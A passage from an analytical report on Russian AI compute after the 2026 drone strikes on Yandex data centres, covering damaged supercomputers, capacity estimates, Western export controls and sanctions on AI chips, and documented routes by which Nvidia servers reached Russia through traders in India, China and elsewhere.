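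Eleven days later Yandex's press service contradicted it, telling Российская газета that the attacks had not damaged any of the three machines. It said the company had removed them from their old locations and was installing them at new ones, and that they would continue to support Yandex's services and train its language models. CNews noted that the company gave no date for this. Radio Svoboda, the Russian service of RFE/RL, reported only that Yandex "asserts" the machines survived.

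Yandex has an obvious interest in reassuring investors and customers. Its shares fell by more than 3% after the first strike and about 4% after the second, and its cloud business had about 64,000 customers who could leave. But it has been fairly frank about other losses. It issued a statement blaming drones for the Sasovo fire, which the news agency Interfax then softened to "an incident occurred", according to The Insider. Yandex later admitted that some customers' data was permanently lost.

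The claim is also physically plausible. Chervonenkis and Lyapunov have 336 servers between them, in a data centre designed for tens of thousands, so a fire in part of the building could easily have missed them. Smoke is more likely to have reached them, and machines described as "undamaged" may have needed cleaning or some new boards. Most of the chips probably survived. The presence of all three machines on the November Top500 list doesn't confirm this, because their listed speeds date from 2021.

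Both accounts could be largely right, because the machines may be intact but unusable for months. Together they have 3,776 A100s. At 40% utilisation, Yandex loses about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for every month they are switched off, enough to train one model with 20 billion active parameters.

The move should at least make another attack less damaging. Yandex told Российская газета that the three are independent clusters and will go to separate sites, whereas two of them used to share a building. Splitting the clusters further would protect the chips better, but it would slow training.

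### Repairs and lost data

Yandex restored its services much faster than it can repair the buildings. Most services were back by 11 November, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). On 10 November, the company said that customers could again reach about 97% of the cloud data affected by the strikes, and that the other 3% was permanently lost. Full repairs could take up to six months, or until April 2027 if counted from the strikes, according to the business daily Kommersant, cited by The Moscow Times. Experts consulted by Euronews said repairs could take months or years.

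Yandex probably lost the 3% because some files were stored at only one site. It automatically copies ordinary cloud files to several data centres, but customers who rent virtual machines (simulated computers that run on Yandex's servers) have to arrange their own backups, as Meduza explains. The loss suggests that fire or smoke destroyed at least some storage equipment. It is weak evidence of damage to the GPUs, which sit in different servers and may have been in a different part of the building.

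97% in a month is a good result compared with the nearest similar case. Iran attacked Amazon's data centres in the Gulf in the spring of 2026. According to Meduza, Amazon announced in September that it had permanently lost the customer data in all its Bahrain zones and one zone in the United Arab Emirates, and was still trying to recover data from two others.

Yandex also made agreements with its competitors Selectel, K2Cloud and VK Cloud to help customers move to them, which put more pressure on a market already short of space. Коммерсантъ puts the unmet demand for data-centre capacity before the strikes at 150–200 megawatts. The three supercomputers need perhaps 3 megawatts at full load, so a shortage of space is unlikely to delay them for long. Customers who want to rent thousands of servers will find it much harder to get capacity.

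The government has so far responded mostly with protective measures. On 21 October the digital ministry announced a headquarters for defending communications networks, chiefly against drones. It has drawn up a list of the most important sites and is working with the Defence Ministry, according to Коммерсантъ. Its deputy minister, Dmitry Ugnivenko, stressed backup capacity, which lets operators keep services running after they lose a key site. For AI training that would mean a second cluster, which few Russian owners can afford to leave idle.

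### Where the 11% figure comes from

The Moscow Times reported that the sites hit in October had roughly 11% of Russia's data-centre capacity. The figure comes from the newspaper's own 12 October explainer, by Benson, so it can only cover the three Yandex sites, not those of Sber and VKontakte.

The three sites have about 115 megawatts of electrical capacity, or 11% of a national total of roughly 1,050 megawatts. Other estimates of the national total are much higher. The property consultancy NF Group estimated that commercial, corporate and state data centres had about 1.8 gigawatts at the start of 2026, Kommersant reports. IPG.Estate, another consultancy, counted 3.6 gigawatts a year earlier by including cryptocurrency mines. The national grid operator's figure, which also includes mining, had reached 5.4 gigawatts by autumn, according to Kommersant's *Мощность ЦОД и объектов майнинга в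 России выросла в 2026 году* (2026).

| National total used | Gigawatts | Share of the three Yandex sites (115 MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Implied by the 11% figure | 1.05 | 11% |
| NF Group, early 2026 | 1.8 | 6.4% |
| IPG.Estate, early 2025, with mining | 3.6 | 3.2% |
| Grid operator, autumn 2026, with mining | 5.4 | 2.1% |

Mining machines cannot run websites or train models, so NF Group's total is the most sensible of these. The 11% may come from counting only commercial sites.

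The strikes shut down only part of the 115 megawatts. Sasovo and Vladimir, which had 52 to 66 megawatts between them, stopped completely, and an unknown part of Kaluga also stopped. The range depends on which capacity the total includes for Kaluga. The Insider's *Drones attack two Yandex data centers in two days* (2026) reports that Yandex designed Kaluga for 63 megawatts and that its grid connection allowed 49 in 2024.

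None of these percentages is a share of AI compute. Most of the electricity in a Yandex data centre goes to search, email, storage and customers' websites. Yandex lists Chervonenkis's power as 583, evidently in kilowatts, which is half a percent of the three sites' capacity. By their published figures, all three supercomputers together account for about 1% of that capacity. They make up about 12% of the 10,000 H100-equivalents that Russia probably had before the strikes, but the similarity to the 11% figure is a coincidence.

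The electricity figures are consistent with a larger loss. Yandex has not disclosed what equipment was in Kaluga, which opened in December 2023 and is a natural place for any AI chips it bought after the invasion. A tenth of the site's grid connection would power more than 3,000 H100s, which would have well over twice the computing power of the three supercomputers. There is no evidence that Yandex had that many there, but if it did, Kaluga was the most damaging of its three losses, even though press coverage has focused on the named supercomputers.

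### Has Russia fallen behind Kazakhstan?

T-invariant had warned that Russia might fall behind Kazakhstan. Whether it did in November depends on which Russian machines are counted. Kazakhstan's two listed machines have 864 chips, each as fast as an H100.

| What is counted (H100-equivalents) | Russia before the strikes | Russia without Yandex's three machines | Kazakhstan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines on the Top500 | 1,590 | 400 | 864 |
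| Low estimate for Russia | 1,930 | 740 | 864 |
| High estimate for Russia | 12,030 | 10,840 | 864 |

Russia stayed ahead of Kazakhstan on the November list because Yandex's machines are still on it. Russia's five entries have a combined measured speed of 69 petaflops. Kazakhstan's 864 chips have a theoretical peak of about 58 petaflops in the same 64-bit arithmetic, and measured speeds are always lower than the peak.

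T-invariant's warning probably did come true for the Top500 machines that were still running. With Yandex's three switched off, Kazakhstan had about twice as much listed AI compute as Russia, and its larger machine was nearly twice as fast as Christofari Neo, Russia's fastest remaining listed machine. But if Yandex restarts Chervonenkis alone, Russia's listed total will rise to about 900 H100-equivalents, slightly more than Kazakhstan's.

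For the two countries as a whole, the warning is probably wrong. It holds only under the low estimate for Russia, which leaves out Sber's reported 9,000 GPUs. If those GPUs exist, they have more computing power than Kazakhstan's two machines, even if they are all gaming cards. This would not hold if the strike on Sber's data centre destroyed a large share of them. Kazakhstan may also have unlisted chips, but it would need thousands to match the more likely estimates for Russia.

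## Which chips and servers do sanctions keep from Russia?

Under the 2022 bans, sellers in the United States, the EU, Britain, Japan and Taiwan need a licence to send AI chips and servers to Russia, which they are unlikely to get. American law also covers Nvidia chips that never pass through the United States. The bans have few gaps on paper, but they are much weaker in practice when the first buyer is a trader in a country that has not sanctioned Russia, who can often buy the same server legally and then send it on to Russia.

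### The American ban

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which goods need an export licence. Its main list of sensitive goods has categories numbered 0 to 9, with electronics in category 3 and computers in category 4. Goods that fall under US export law but are not on the list, mostly ordinary commercial products, have the code EAR99.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) imposed its main controls on 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, through *Implementation of Sanctions Against Russia Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2022). The controls required a licence to send Russia anything in categories 3 to 9 of the Commerce Control List, and BIS's policy was to refuse applications. CNAS (2022), an American think tank, noted that the rules were still generally meant to let purely commercial goods through, and that the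 few exceptions mostly concerned personal communications and civil aviation.

In April, BIS's *Expansion of Sanctions Against Russia and Belarus Under the Export Administration Regulations* extended the licence requirement to every category. In May BIS began adding goods by customs code, partly to match the EU's controls, according to the rule's text as quoted by Descartes, a trade software company. A year later the codes covered all the chapters for machinery, electronics and instruments. Since then, even an ordinary web server with no AI chips has needed a licence.

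### Why a chip made in Taiwan falls under American law

Nvidia designs its chips in California, but the company TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan. A trader could fly one from Taipei to Moscow without it entering the United States. The foreign direct product rule addresses such cases by applying US export law to goods made abroad if American technology played a specified part in making them.

BIS wrote two versions for Russia in February 2022. One applies to military users and the other to everybody else, as the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Foreign Direct Product Rules for Russia* explains. For an H100 on its way to an ordinary Russian company, the general version works as follows:

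1. **Production.** The chip must be the direct product of listed American technology or software, or come from a plant that is itself such a product. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, one "major component" of the plant is enough. The H100 qualifies both ways. Nvidia's engineers use American design software, and TSMC etches and inspects the wafers with American machines. It makes no difference that TSMC's most famous machines, which print the circuits, are Dutch.
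2. **Classification.** The chip must be on the control list, because the general version leaves out EAR99 goods, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Frequently Asked Questions Foreign Direct Product (FDP) and De Minimus Rules* (2022). The H100 is on it.
3. **Destination.** The seller must have "knowledge" that the chip is going to Russia. In US export law this includes being aware of a high probability, so a trader cannot escape the rule by avoiding obvious questions.
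4. **Licence.** If all three conditions hold, the seller needs a licence from BIS, even if the seller is a Taiwanese company with no American staff.

The military version also covers EAR99 goods. BIS exempts countries with similar controls, such as EU members, from much of this because their own authorities already decide on such exports.

How well the rule works depends on what the seller has to lose. TSMC could not run its factories without American machines, spare parts and software, so it has a strong reason to obey. A small trading company with a rented office has much less to lose, especially if its owner never travels to the United States and can open another company under a new name.

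### What the AI-chip thresholds add

In October 2022, BIS also began to control AI chips by their performance, mainly to hold back China. The thresholds below date from its revision of October 2023. They use a rating called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = peak speed in teraflops × bits per number

BIS uses the number format that gives the highest result. Multiplying by the number of bits keeps a chip from scoring higher merely because its maker quotes an 8-bit speed. The H100's TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800, and its 8-bit speed gives the same result.

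A chip is in the upper tier if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density (TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres) is at least 5.92. The density test stops makers from avoiding the limit by splitting an advanced design into several small chips. A lower tier covers weaker data-centre chips with either a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

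| Nvidia chip | TPP | Area (mm²) | Performance density | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 2,000 | 815 | 2.5 | none |
| A100 (2020) | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | upper |
| RTX 4090 (2022, gaming) | 5,285 | 609 | 8.7 | upper |
| H100 (2022) | 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 | upper |

These thresholds change almost nothing for direct shipments to Russia. The V100, the chip in Sber's first Christofari, is below all of them, but sending one to Russia still requires a licence.

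The 2023 US chip rule matters because it covers countries around Russia. A seller needs a licence to send an upper-tier chip to Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Armenia or the United Arab Emirates, among others. Kazakhstan's 864 H200s would have needed one. The rule also covers sales almost anywhere in the world to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Russia, so a seller would need a licence to supply H100s to a Yandex subsidiary in Istanbul. But selling to a locally owned company in Turkey or India required no licence under that rule. In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to extend the requirement to nearly every country, but in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the change.

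### Sanctions lists and the Russian AI companies

Country-wide rules restrict goods. Sanctions lists restrict dealings with particular companies and people, and what they forbid varies a lot.

| List | Effect | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| US Treasury's blocking list | Freezes assets and forbids Americans almost all dealings, including with companies that listed parties own 50% or more of | Sber (April 2022), T-Bank (July 2023), the chipmaker Mikron (March 2022) |
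| BIS's Entity List | Requires a licence for goods under US export law, usually including EAR99 goods | 45 Russian military users moved there in February 2022 |
| EU asset-freeze list | Freezes assets and forbids providing money or goods of value | Sber (July 2022), T-Bank (February 2023) |
| EU Annex IV | Closes most remaining exceptions for goods with military uses | 51 companies and organisations added in July 2026 |
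| UK asset-freeze list | Freezes assets and forbids providing money or goods of value | The chip designers Baikal Electronics and MCST (May 2022) |

The 45 military users come from a March 2022 rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security, and the 51 additions to Annex IV come from *21st package of sanctions*, a statement by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS).

Yandex and VK have faced lighter sanctions than Sber. Yandex was on neither the American blocking list nor the EU's asset-freeze list when its Dutch parent sold the Russian business in July 2024, although Ukraine had sanctioned it in 2017. The US Treasury blocked VK's chief executive, Vladimir Kiriyenko, in February 2022, but that does not automatically block a company he runs but does not own. The companies' status may have changed since, because the EU has added about 1,900 names to its lists since July 2026 alone.

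The chip ban covers the whole country, so Nvidia may not sell an H100 to either Yandex or Sber. A blocking listing mainly makes it harder to arrange related services such as payment, insurance, repairs and software.

Russian server makers have faced American controls for longer than most Russian companies that train models. BIS put T-Platforms, which later built Moscow State University's Lomonosov-2 supercomputer, on the Entity List in March 2013, a year before Russia annexed Crimea, and removed it at the end of 2013.

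### Suppliers and banks in other countries

The lists also include companies outside Russia. In March 2022, BIS added 91 parties in ten countries, including Kazakhstan, Singapore, Spain and Britain, in *Further Imposition of Sanctions Against Russia With the Addition of Certain Entities* (2022). A later BIS rule, reproduced by FR Tracker, extended the foreign direct product rule to listed "procurement entities", which buy for Russia and may be based elsewhere. A supplier in Taiwan can therefore break US law by selling a chip to one of these listed companies, even if the supplier has never heard of the final Russian customer.

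Sanctions listings work badly against companies that exist only to make a few purchases, because investigating a trading company costs far more than registering a new one. Established distributors are more vulnerable because they depend on continuing supplies from Nvidia, Dell and other large manufacturers.

An executive order of December 2023 allows the US Treasury to cut foreign banks off from the dollar system, or freeze all their American assets, for significant transactions involving Russia's military-industrial base. These are called secondary sanctions because they apply to foreigners whose dealings have no American connection. In June 2024 the Treasury widened "military-industrial base" to include everyone it had blocked under its main Russia order, including Sber. Since then, a bank in China or Turkey has risked these penalties if it handles a large payment from Sber, whatever the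 money is for.

The threat is credible because the Treasury used these powers to block Keremet Bank in Kyrgyzstan in January 2025. Most banks earn too little from Russian trade to risk their dollar business, so a trader who finds a server to buy may still struggle to get paid for it.

### The rules in Europe and Asia

The EU's main trade regulation, 833/2014, forbids selling or supplying controlled goods to Russia "directly or indirectly", and its annexes cover both advanced chips and computers. But the EU has no equivalent of the foreign direct product rule. Its regulation binds EU citizens, companies registered in the EU and business done there. It mostly doesn't apply to an Indian trader who buys a server in Germany and later ships it from Mumbai to Moscow.

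To try to close this gap, the EU has since 20 March 2024 required exporters of certain goods to include a contract clause forbidding the buyer to re-export them to Russia. The contract must provide adequate remedies for a breach, such as a penalty or termination, and the exporter must report any breach it discovers to its national authority. Sales to close partners, including the United States and Japan, are exempt. The clause gives honest distributors a reason to check their own customers, but it is weak against dishonest ones because the exporter must first find out about the resale and then sue in a foreign court.

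The goods covered by the clause include those on the common high-priority list, which the EU, the United States, Britain and Japan drew up together. The list has 50 customs codes, chosen largely because Ukraine kept finding such parts in Russian missiles and drones. Integrated circuits are in the top tier, and processing units, the heading for many servers, are in a lower tier. Because customs codes do not distinguish an H100 from a cheap processor in a drone, the list also slows Russian AI, though it was not designed to.

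Covington's *US, UK and EU Impose Additional Sanctions and Export Controls* (2022) describes how Britain put many of its first measures into law on 1 March 2022. They included a ban on "critical-industry" goods, among them computers and electronics. Japan banned exports of chips and computers the same month. Taiwan followed in April with limits that covered chips performing more than 5 billion operations a second, a threshold that an H100 exceeds more than ten thousand times over.

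### The position in December 2026

Recent EU packages have mostly added names to the sanctions lists, since few types of useful hardware remain to be banned. The 18th package, of July 2025, listed 26 more entities for supporting the Russian arms industry, 11 of them in Turkey, China and Hong Kong, according to European Outdoor Group's *EU adopts 18th sanctions package against Russia*. The package also included a general provision against evading export controls through third countries. The 21st, of July 2026, added 218 listings, according to Global Sanctions' *EU adopts 21st Russia sanctions package* (2026).

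The largest single expansion of the EU's sanctions list against Russia came on 12 October, when the EU added 826 organisations and 743 people, according to Российская газета's *Кто попал под 22-й пакет антироссийских санкций ЕС* (2026). Meduza's *EU approves largest expansion of sanctions list against Russia* (2026) reports that Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, said more than half of the names have links to ballistic missile production. The additions include research institutes, factories and heads of space companies, so the aim was clearly to hinder weapons production, not AI.

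In November the EU also listed Wildberries, Russia's largest online retailer, according to УНН's *ЕС одобрил новые санкции против России и готовит 22-й пакет*. That matters more for companies like Yandex because it shows the EU is willing to list a big civilian internet business.

Meduza and Российская газета called the October listings the 22nd package, but the European Commission has since used that number for a broader proposal, presented on 23 November. Xinhua's *European Commission proposes 22nd round of sanctions against Russia* (2026) lists measures on banks, cryptocurrency, oil, electricity and sport, but none specifically on chips or servers. The proposal would cut about 60 more Russian banks off from SWIFT, the messaging system for international payments, and target third countries that help Russia evade sanctions. Any effect on Russia's supply of AI hardware would most likely come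 from making payments harder. EU governments must approve the proposal unanimously and had not done so by 5 December.

The most relevant proposal in Washington is the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to check where exported AI chips are. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025 with China in mind. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December 2026 to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, the last approval they needed. The act is likely to become law, since Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

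The strictest version of the check would require the chip to reply to a signal sent over the internet. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the round-trip time limits how far away the chip can be. If a checking server in Dubai gets a genuine reply within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. A reply from Moscow, about 3,700 kilometres away, would take at least 37 milliseconds. Adding a delay can only make a chip look farther away than it is.

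The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible" in March. But Nvidia representatives told Bill Foster, a congressman co-sponsoring the bill, that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster says they never put this in writing. The technical objection looks weak, since measuring the delay of a signed reply is simple for a modern server.

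The actual requirement could be much looser. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the version a House committee passed in March lets the Commerce Department choose from several methods, including "periodic" inspections that a smuggler could prepare for. It also gives the department up to a year to introduce the requirement. Rehman has no legal training, but the quoted text supports both points. The main provision requires a way to verify whether someone has diverted a chip, but does not require the chip to stop working. A server in Moscow that never connects to the internet would show up as missing but keep training models. The requirement would also not affect chips already in Russia.

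### Following one server to Moscow

Suppose an American manufacturer sells a server with eight H100s to a trader in Turkey or India. The chips alone cost about $272,000 at their release price. The trader sells the server to an importer in Moscow, which delivers it to Sber. The table covers the case where the 2023 chip rule applies and nobody obtains a licence.

| Step | Under US law | Under other laws |
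|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer sells to the trader | Legal if the manufacturer had no reason to expect resale to Russia; a violation if it ignored clear warning signs | Usually legal |
| The trader ships to Moscow | The trader violates export controls | Often legal where the trader is based |
| A freight company carries the server | A violation if the company knows about the illegal export | Depends on the route; the EU restricts transit |
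| A local bank handles the payment | The bank risks secondary sanctions | Often legal |
| The importer and Sber take delivery | Both commit a violation if they know how the server got there | Legal in Russia if it allows parallel import of that brand |
| The manufacturer repairs the server | A violation if it knows about the illegal export, and Sber is also a blocked party | EU and UK sanctions would also forbid European staff to help |

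US law is by far the broadest, since it can apply to everyone in the chain. A deliberate violation of export controls can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. But prosecutors first need custody of the trader, and the trader's own country may have no reason to extradite someone who has broken none of its laws.

If the manufacturer sold the same server from a warehouse in the Netherlands, the contract would also need the EU clause banning resale to Russia. The trader would breach that clause by reselling the server to Russia, and the manufacturer would have to report the breach to the Dutch authorities. EU governments could then add the trader to Annex IV, which would stop European suppliers from selling it more such goods.

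The manufacturer would need an American licence before shipping to a buyer in Kazakhstan or the Emirates, which gives BIS a chance to examine the buyer and refuse. With a local buyer in Turkey or India, the manufacturer has to make that judgement alone, and it loses the sale if it refuses.

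## How does Nvidia hardware still reach Russia?

Nvidia servers reach Russia through traders in countries that have not joined the sanctions. In the largest documented case, an Indian drug company shipped about 8,000 H100s to Russia in five months of 2024, which would make up most of the AI compute the country probably has. The trade seems to have shrunk a lot since then, and Russian buyers now pay about twice the American price for a server. But the evidence for this comes mostly from Russian companies that sell or rent servers, and no published customs data seem detailed enough to confirm it.

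### From the factory to a Russian importer

Nvidia supplies its data-centre chips to companies such as Dell, Supermicro and Lenovo, which build them into servers. Distributors buy the servers in bulk and sell them to resellers, who sell them to the businesses that will use them. A manufacturer usually knows its distributors well but very little about a reseller's customers. Servers can reach Russia when a reseller in a country without sanctions on Russia sells them to a Russian importer, often a small trading company, which then sells them to a bank, a cloud provider or a research institute.

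More than 300 companies have sold Nvidia products to Russian buyers since February 2022, according to an analysis of customs records by the Finnish broadcaster Yle. RBC-Ukraine's *Russia purchased more than €100 million worth of Nvidia chips* reports that the sellers include firms in China, the United Arab Emirates, Thailand and Serbia, and that most made only one sale. TechSpot's *At least $108 million in Nvidia hardware has reached Russia* (2026) adds that nearly 80 of the sellers, about a quarter, have appeared on American or EU sanctions lists.

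Importing Nvidia hardware is usually legal under Russian law. Trademark owners could once stop others from importing their goods into Russia without permission, but in March 2022 the government suspended that right for brands and products on a list that the Ministry of Industry and Trade maintains. Importing these goods without the maker's consent is known as parallel import. The list protects importers from legal action by the brand and from Russian customs officers, but it doesn't make the export legal in the country the goods came from.

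### Shreya Life Sciences and its Dell servers

In October 2024, Bloomberg reported that Shreya Life Sciences, a drug company based in Mumbai, had also become a major exporter of AI servers. Sujit Kumar Singh founded the company in Moscow in 1995, and Russia has long been its main foreign market.

Bloomberg analysed shipping records from the trade-tracking firms ImportGenius and NBD and found that Shreya sent Russia 1,111 Dell PowerEdge XE9680 servers worth $300 million between April and August 2024. Its drug sales to Russia from January 2022 to August 2024 came to only $22 million. The records include specifications for 998 of the servers, all of which had H100s. The XE9680 holds eight GPUs, so those servers contained 7,984 H100s. If the other 113 had the same chips, the total was 8,888.

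The price is consistent with fully equipped servers. Shreya charged an average of about $260,000 per server, slightly less than the release price of eight H100s. So the Russian importers paid little or nothing extra to get round the sanctions, at least at the Indian border.

These shipments almost rule out the low estimate of Russia's AI compute, 1,930 H100-equivalents, unless the importers resold most of the servers abroad. The 7,984 confirmed H100s and the five Russian machines on the Top500 add up to about 9,600 H100-equivalents, close to the best guess of 10,000. That guess relied on an anonymous report that Sber had bought about 9,000 GPUs since 2022. Some or most of Sber's GPUs could be among the confirmed H100s, but the final buyers of Shreya's servers are not public. If Sber got all its GPUs elsewhere and they were all H100s, Russia would have had about 18,600 H100-equivalents before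 the drone strikes.

The servers seem to have entered India through Dell. At least 834 of those that Shreya exported originated in Malaysia, and India imported 1,407 servers of the same model from Malaysia between March and August 2024. According to shipping documents, Dell's Indian subsidiary ordered them from the Singapore branch of another Dell company. It is not known how they then got from Dell to Shreya, because customs records do not cover sales within India.

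Dell told Bloomberg that it stopped selling in Russia in February 2022 and drops partners who break export rules. But if the 834 servers were among the 1,407 Malaysian-made units that India imported, at least 59% of those units went straight on to Russia. In that case, someone in Dell's sales chain probably noticed.

Shreya's first recorded shipment of computer hardware, in September 2022, was worth $755,333 and went to Lanprint, a Russian trader. Shreya later also supplied another company, Silkway. The United States sanctioned both in September 2023, but Shreya had stopped dealing with them two months earlier and moved to a new importer, Main Chain. Main Chain was founded in January 2023, and its general director had previously headed a tourism agency and a tour operator. Together with another trading company, I.S., it received much of the $300 million of servers.

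A second Indian exporter, Hayers Infotech, supplied Main Chain and had the same registered address as Shreya. The two companies exported $434 million of technology to Russia between February 2022 and the time of Bloomberg's report.

In 2022–23 Shreya also owed 7.6 billion rupees, 85% of it to Promsvyazbank, a Russian state bank that has been the main lender to the country's defence industry since 2018. The bank had repeatedly let Shreya put off repayment. That gave it influence over the company, though Bloomberg reported no evidence that the bank arranged the server trade.

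India does not take part in the Western sanctions, so the exports were legal there. The US Treasury put Shreya on its blocking list on 30 October 2024, two days after The Edge Malaysia published the story. The servers had already arrived by then, so the listing could only make it harder for Shreya to continue. No prosecution seems to have followed.

### Cases since then

In the best-documented recent case, several Chinese resellers advertised restricted Nvidia hardware to Russian customers, but no deliveries have been confirmed. WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese firms, identified the resellers in *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline*. On 12 October 2026, one of them, Runli Tech of Foshan, offered 80 servers with B300s, an Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2025. Runli wrote that the servers were in Malaysia and would go through Hong Kong.

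Each of these servers has eight chips, and Nvidia's specifications put a B300 at about 2.3 times the H100's 16-bit speed. The 80 servers would therefore equal about 1,460 H100s, nearly as much as all five Russian machines on the Top500 before the drone strikes. That is a very large stock for a small reseller, so Runli may have been passing on someone else's offer or looking for a buyer before it had any servers. But according to WireScreen, trade data show that Runli has shipped semiconductors and servers to Russian companies in the past three years, so it isn't simply a fraud.

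On 16 November BIS began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Three days later, according to WireScreen, Runli warned its Russian customers that legal re-export was no longer assured, even for GPUs already held in Malaysia or Hong Kong. Runli's route would have broken American law even before the new rule. But a seller has no obvious reason to exaggerate a problem with its own goods, so the warning is fairly good evidence that the rule worried at least one trader. The rule does not cover India, so it does not close the route that Shreya used.

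Luminor, a logistics company in Vantaa, Finland, supplied Nvidia chips at least once to Mayak, a St Petersburg company under EU sanctions. Finnish prosecutors have charged Luminor's chief executive with violating sanctions. He denies the charges, according to nra.lv's *"Nvidia" komponenti nonāk Krievijā, neskatoties uz sankcijām, tostarp no Somijas* (2026), a Latvian report on Yle's findings.

A second Finnish company, Finnlife, was the delivery agent for another shipment to Mayak, of Nvidia computer hardware from Turkey. Finnlife probably handled the paperwork and transport. Its owner says that EU customs authorities cleared everything it carried and that none of it was on a sanctions list. No public figures exist for the number or value of the chips in either shipment, but both were probably small compared with Shreya's.

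American prosecutors have been more active against smuggling to China than to Russia. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes five Justice Department cases involving seemingly legitimate companies, relabelled goods and transit through Southeast Asia. In one, an inspection covered 2,107 servers. Enforcement against smuggling to China can also reduce supplies to Russia, because some of the same traders probably serve both.

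In late 2026, the technology outlet Gamers Nexus reported that Nvidia H100s and H200s had been reaching Russia through Chinese shell companies. According to RBC-Ukraine, that supply was disrupted at the same time as a scandal over smuggled chips forced out Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, whom the company later reinstated. Chinese intermediaries ran short of stock and tried to order from an American IT company, which refused for fear of prosecution. The account is second-hand, comes from a Ukrainian outlet and gives no quantities, so it doesn't show how large the disruption was or whether it lasted.

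There is also no general shortage of chips near the main transit routes. In November, CNews' *Парадоксы мировой чиповой войны. Сотни тысяч дефицитных GPU Nvidia зависли в Гонконге* (2026) reported that hundreds of thousands of H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not let them into mainland China. There is no sign that these chips have gone to Russia, but if there are 200,000 of them, 1% would be 2,000 chips, more than twice as many as in Kazakhstan's two listed machines.

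### How much has the trade shrunk?

Kodik, a Russian AI firm, says that the number of GPU servers entering Russia through parallel import fell from thousands in 2024 to dozens in 2026, and that delivery times rose from two months to six. CNews published these figures on 27 November in an item tagged "Oberon", a company that sells IT equipment. Oberon may want potential customers to think that their usual channels no longer work.

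The 2024 figure is plausible, since Shreya alone sent 1,111 servers in five months. The 2026 figure is harder to check because Kodik's method is not public, and the count may omit purchases by Sber or the armed forces through their own intermediaries. A single sale of 80 servers, the number Runli offered, could also double a total in the dozens.

The next table converts these numbers into compute. It takes "dozens" to mean 50 servers with eight GPUs each.

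| Hardware | GPUs | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Shreya's servers with confirmed H100s, April–August 2024 | 7,984 | 7,984 |
| Runli's offer, October 2026 | 640 | 1,460 |
| Kodik's "dozens" in 2026, if all H100s | 400 | 400 |
| Kodik's "dozens" in 2026, if all B300s | 400 | 910 |

Even if every imported server had the newest chips, the compute Russia gained through this channel in 2026 would be about a ninth of what Shreya supplied in five months of 2024. The fall in compute could be small only if Kodik were missing well over nine-tenths of the trade.

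Oleg Lyubimov, the chief executive of the server-rental company Selectel, said at a conference on 8 October 2026 that Nvidia had begun tracking its exports more closely in mid-2026 (Antipov, 2026, *Серверы с NVIDIA для российского ИИ подорожали до миллиона долларов*). He said that deliveries to Russia were still possible but that getting round the restrictions had become more expensive. A server for modern AI models that costs $450,000–500,000 in the United States now costs at least $1 million in Russia.

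Selectel has an interest here too, because it earns money when companies rent servers instead of buying them, and Lyubimov told the same audience that renting was currently the better deal. But Selectel also buys GPUs for its own cloud, so he should know what they cost. Sergei Belov of the cloud provider Рег.Облако warned against a single estimate for the whole market, but said GPU prices had roughly doubled over the year. His comparison is different because it is with Russian prices a year earlier. Another supplier, Гигант, said in October that demand for AI was outrunning the supply of GPU servers, CNews reported. These companies all work in the same market and may be repeating one another.

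The real premium may be smaller, because American prices usually leave out sales tax while Russian ones often include VAT, which rose to 22% in January 2026. If Lyubimov's $1 million includes VAT, the price before tax is about $820,000, which is 64–82% above the American one. If it doesn't, the premium is 100–122%. Even $820,000 is far more than the Russian importers paid Shreya in 2024, though those importers may have added a large mark-up before reselling the servers.

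### Why customs data cannot settle it

Customs data could be used to check the vendors' claims, but they miss much of the Nvidia hardware. Yle found a little over €100 million ($108 million) of Nvidia products in records going back to February 2022, about a third of the value of Shreya's server shipments in five months. This is probably because Yle counted goods declared as Nvidia products, while customs records list Shreya's machines as Dell servers. Yle's figure is therefore a minimum, and it probably covers mainly loose chips, graphics cards and small modules.

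Intel processors are another example of how inaccurate customs records can be. TechSpot reported that Russian customs figures showed imports of these processors falling by 95% in 2024. Yet one Russian computer maker, Rikor, said it had bought more than 120,000 processors that year, about 30% more than the year before. An industry executive suggested that import documents often did not use the word "processor". If GPU importers also leave out such terms, a collapse in recorded GPU imports could partly reflect a change in paperwork.

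Figures for the whole Russian server market would not reveal a loss of GPU servers either. The electronics maker Fplus put the market at 140,000–150,000 servers in 2025, the same as in 2024, according to CNews. Even a few thousand GPU servers would be only about 2% of the total, too few for their disappearance to show in such a rough estimate. Yadro, a competitor, confirmed Fplus's estimate of the market's value but not the number of servers.

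The fall is probably real, since Kodik, Selectel, Runli and Gamers Nexus all describe a harder market from different positions. But its size is very uncertain, because the only figure for 2026 is Kodik's, which could be several times too high or too low.

### The memory shortage and Russia's own import limits

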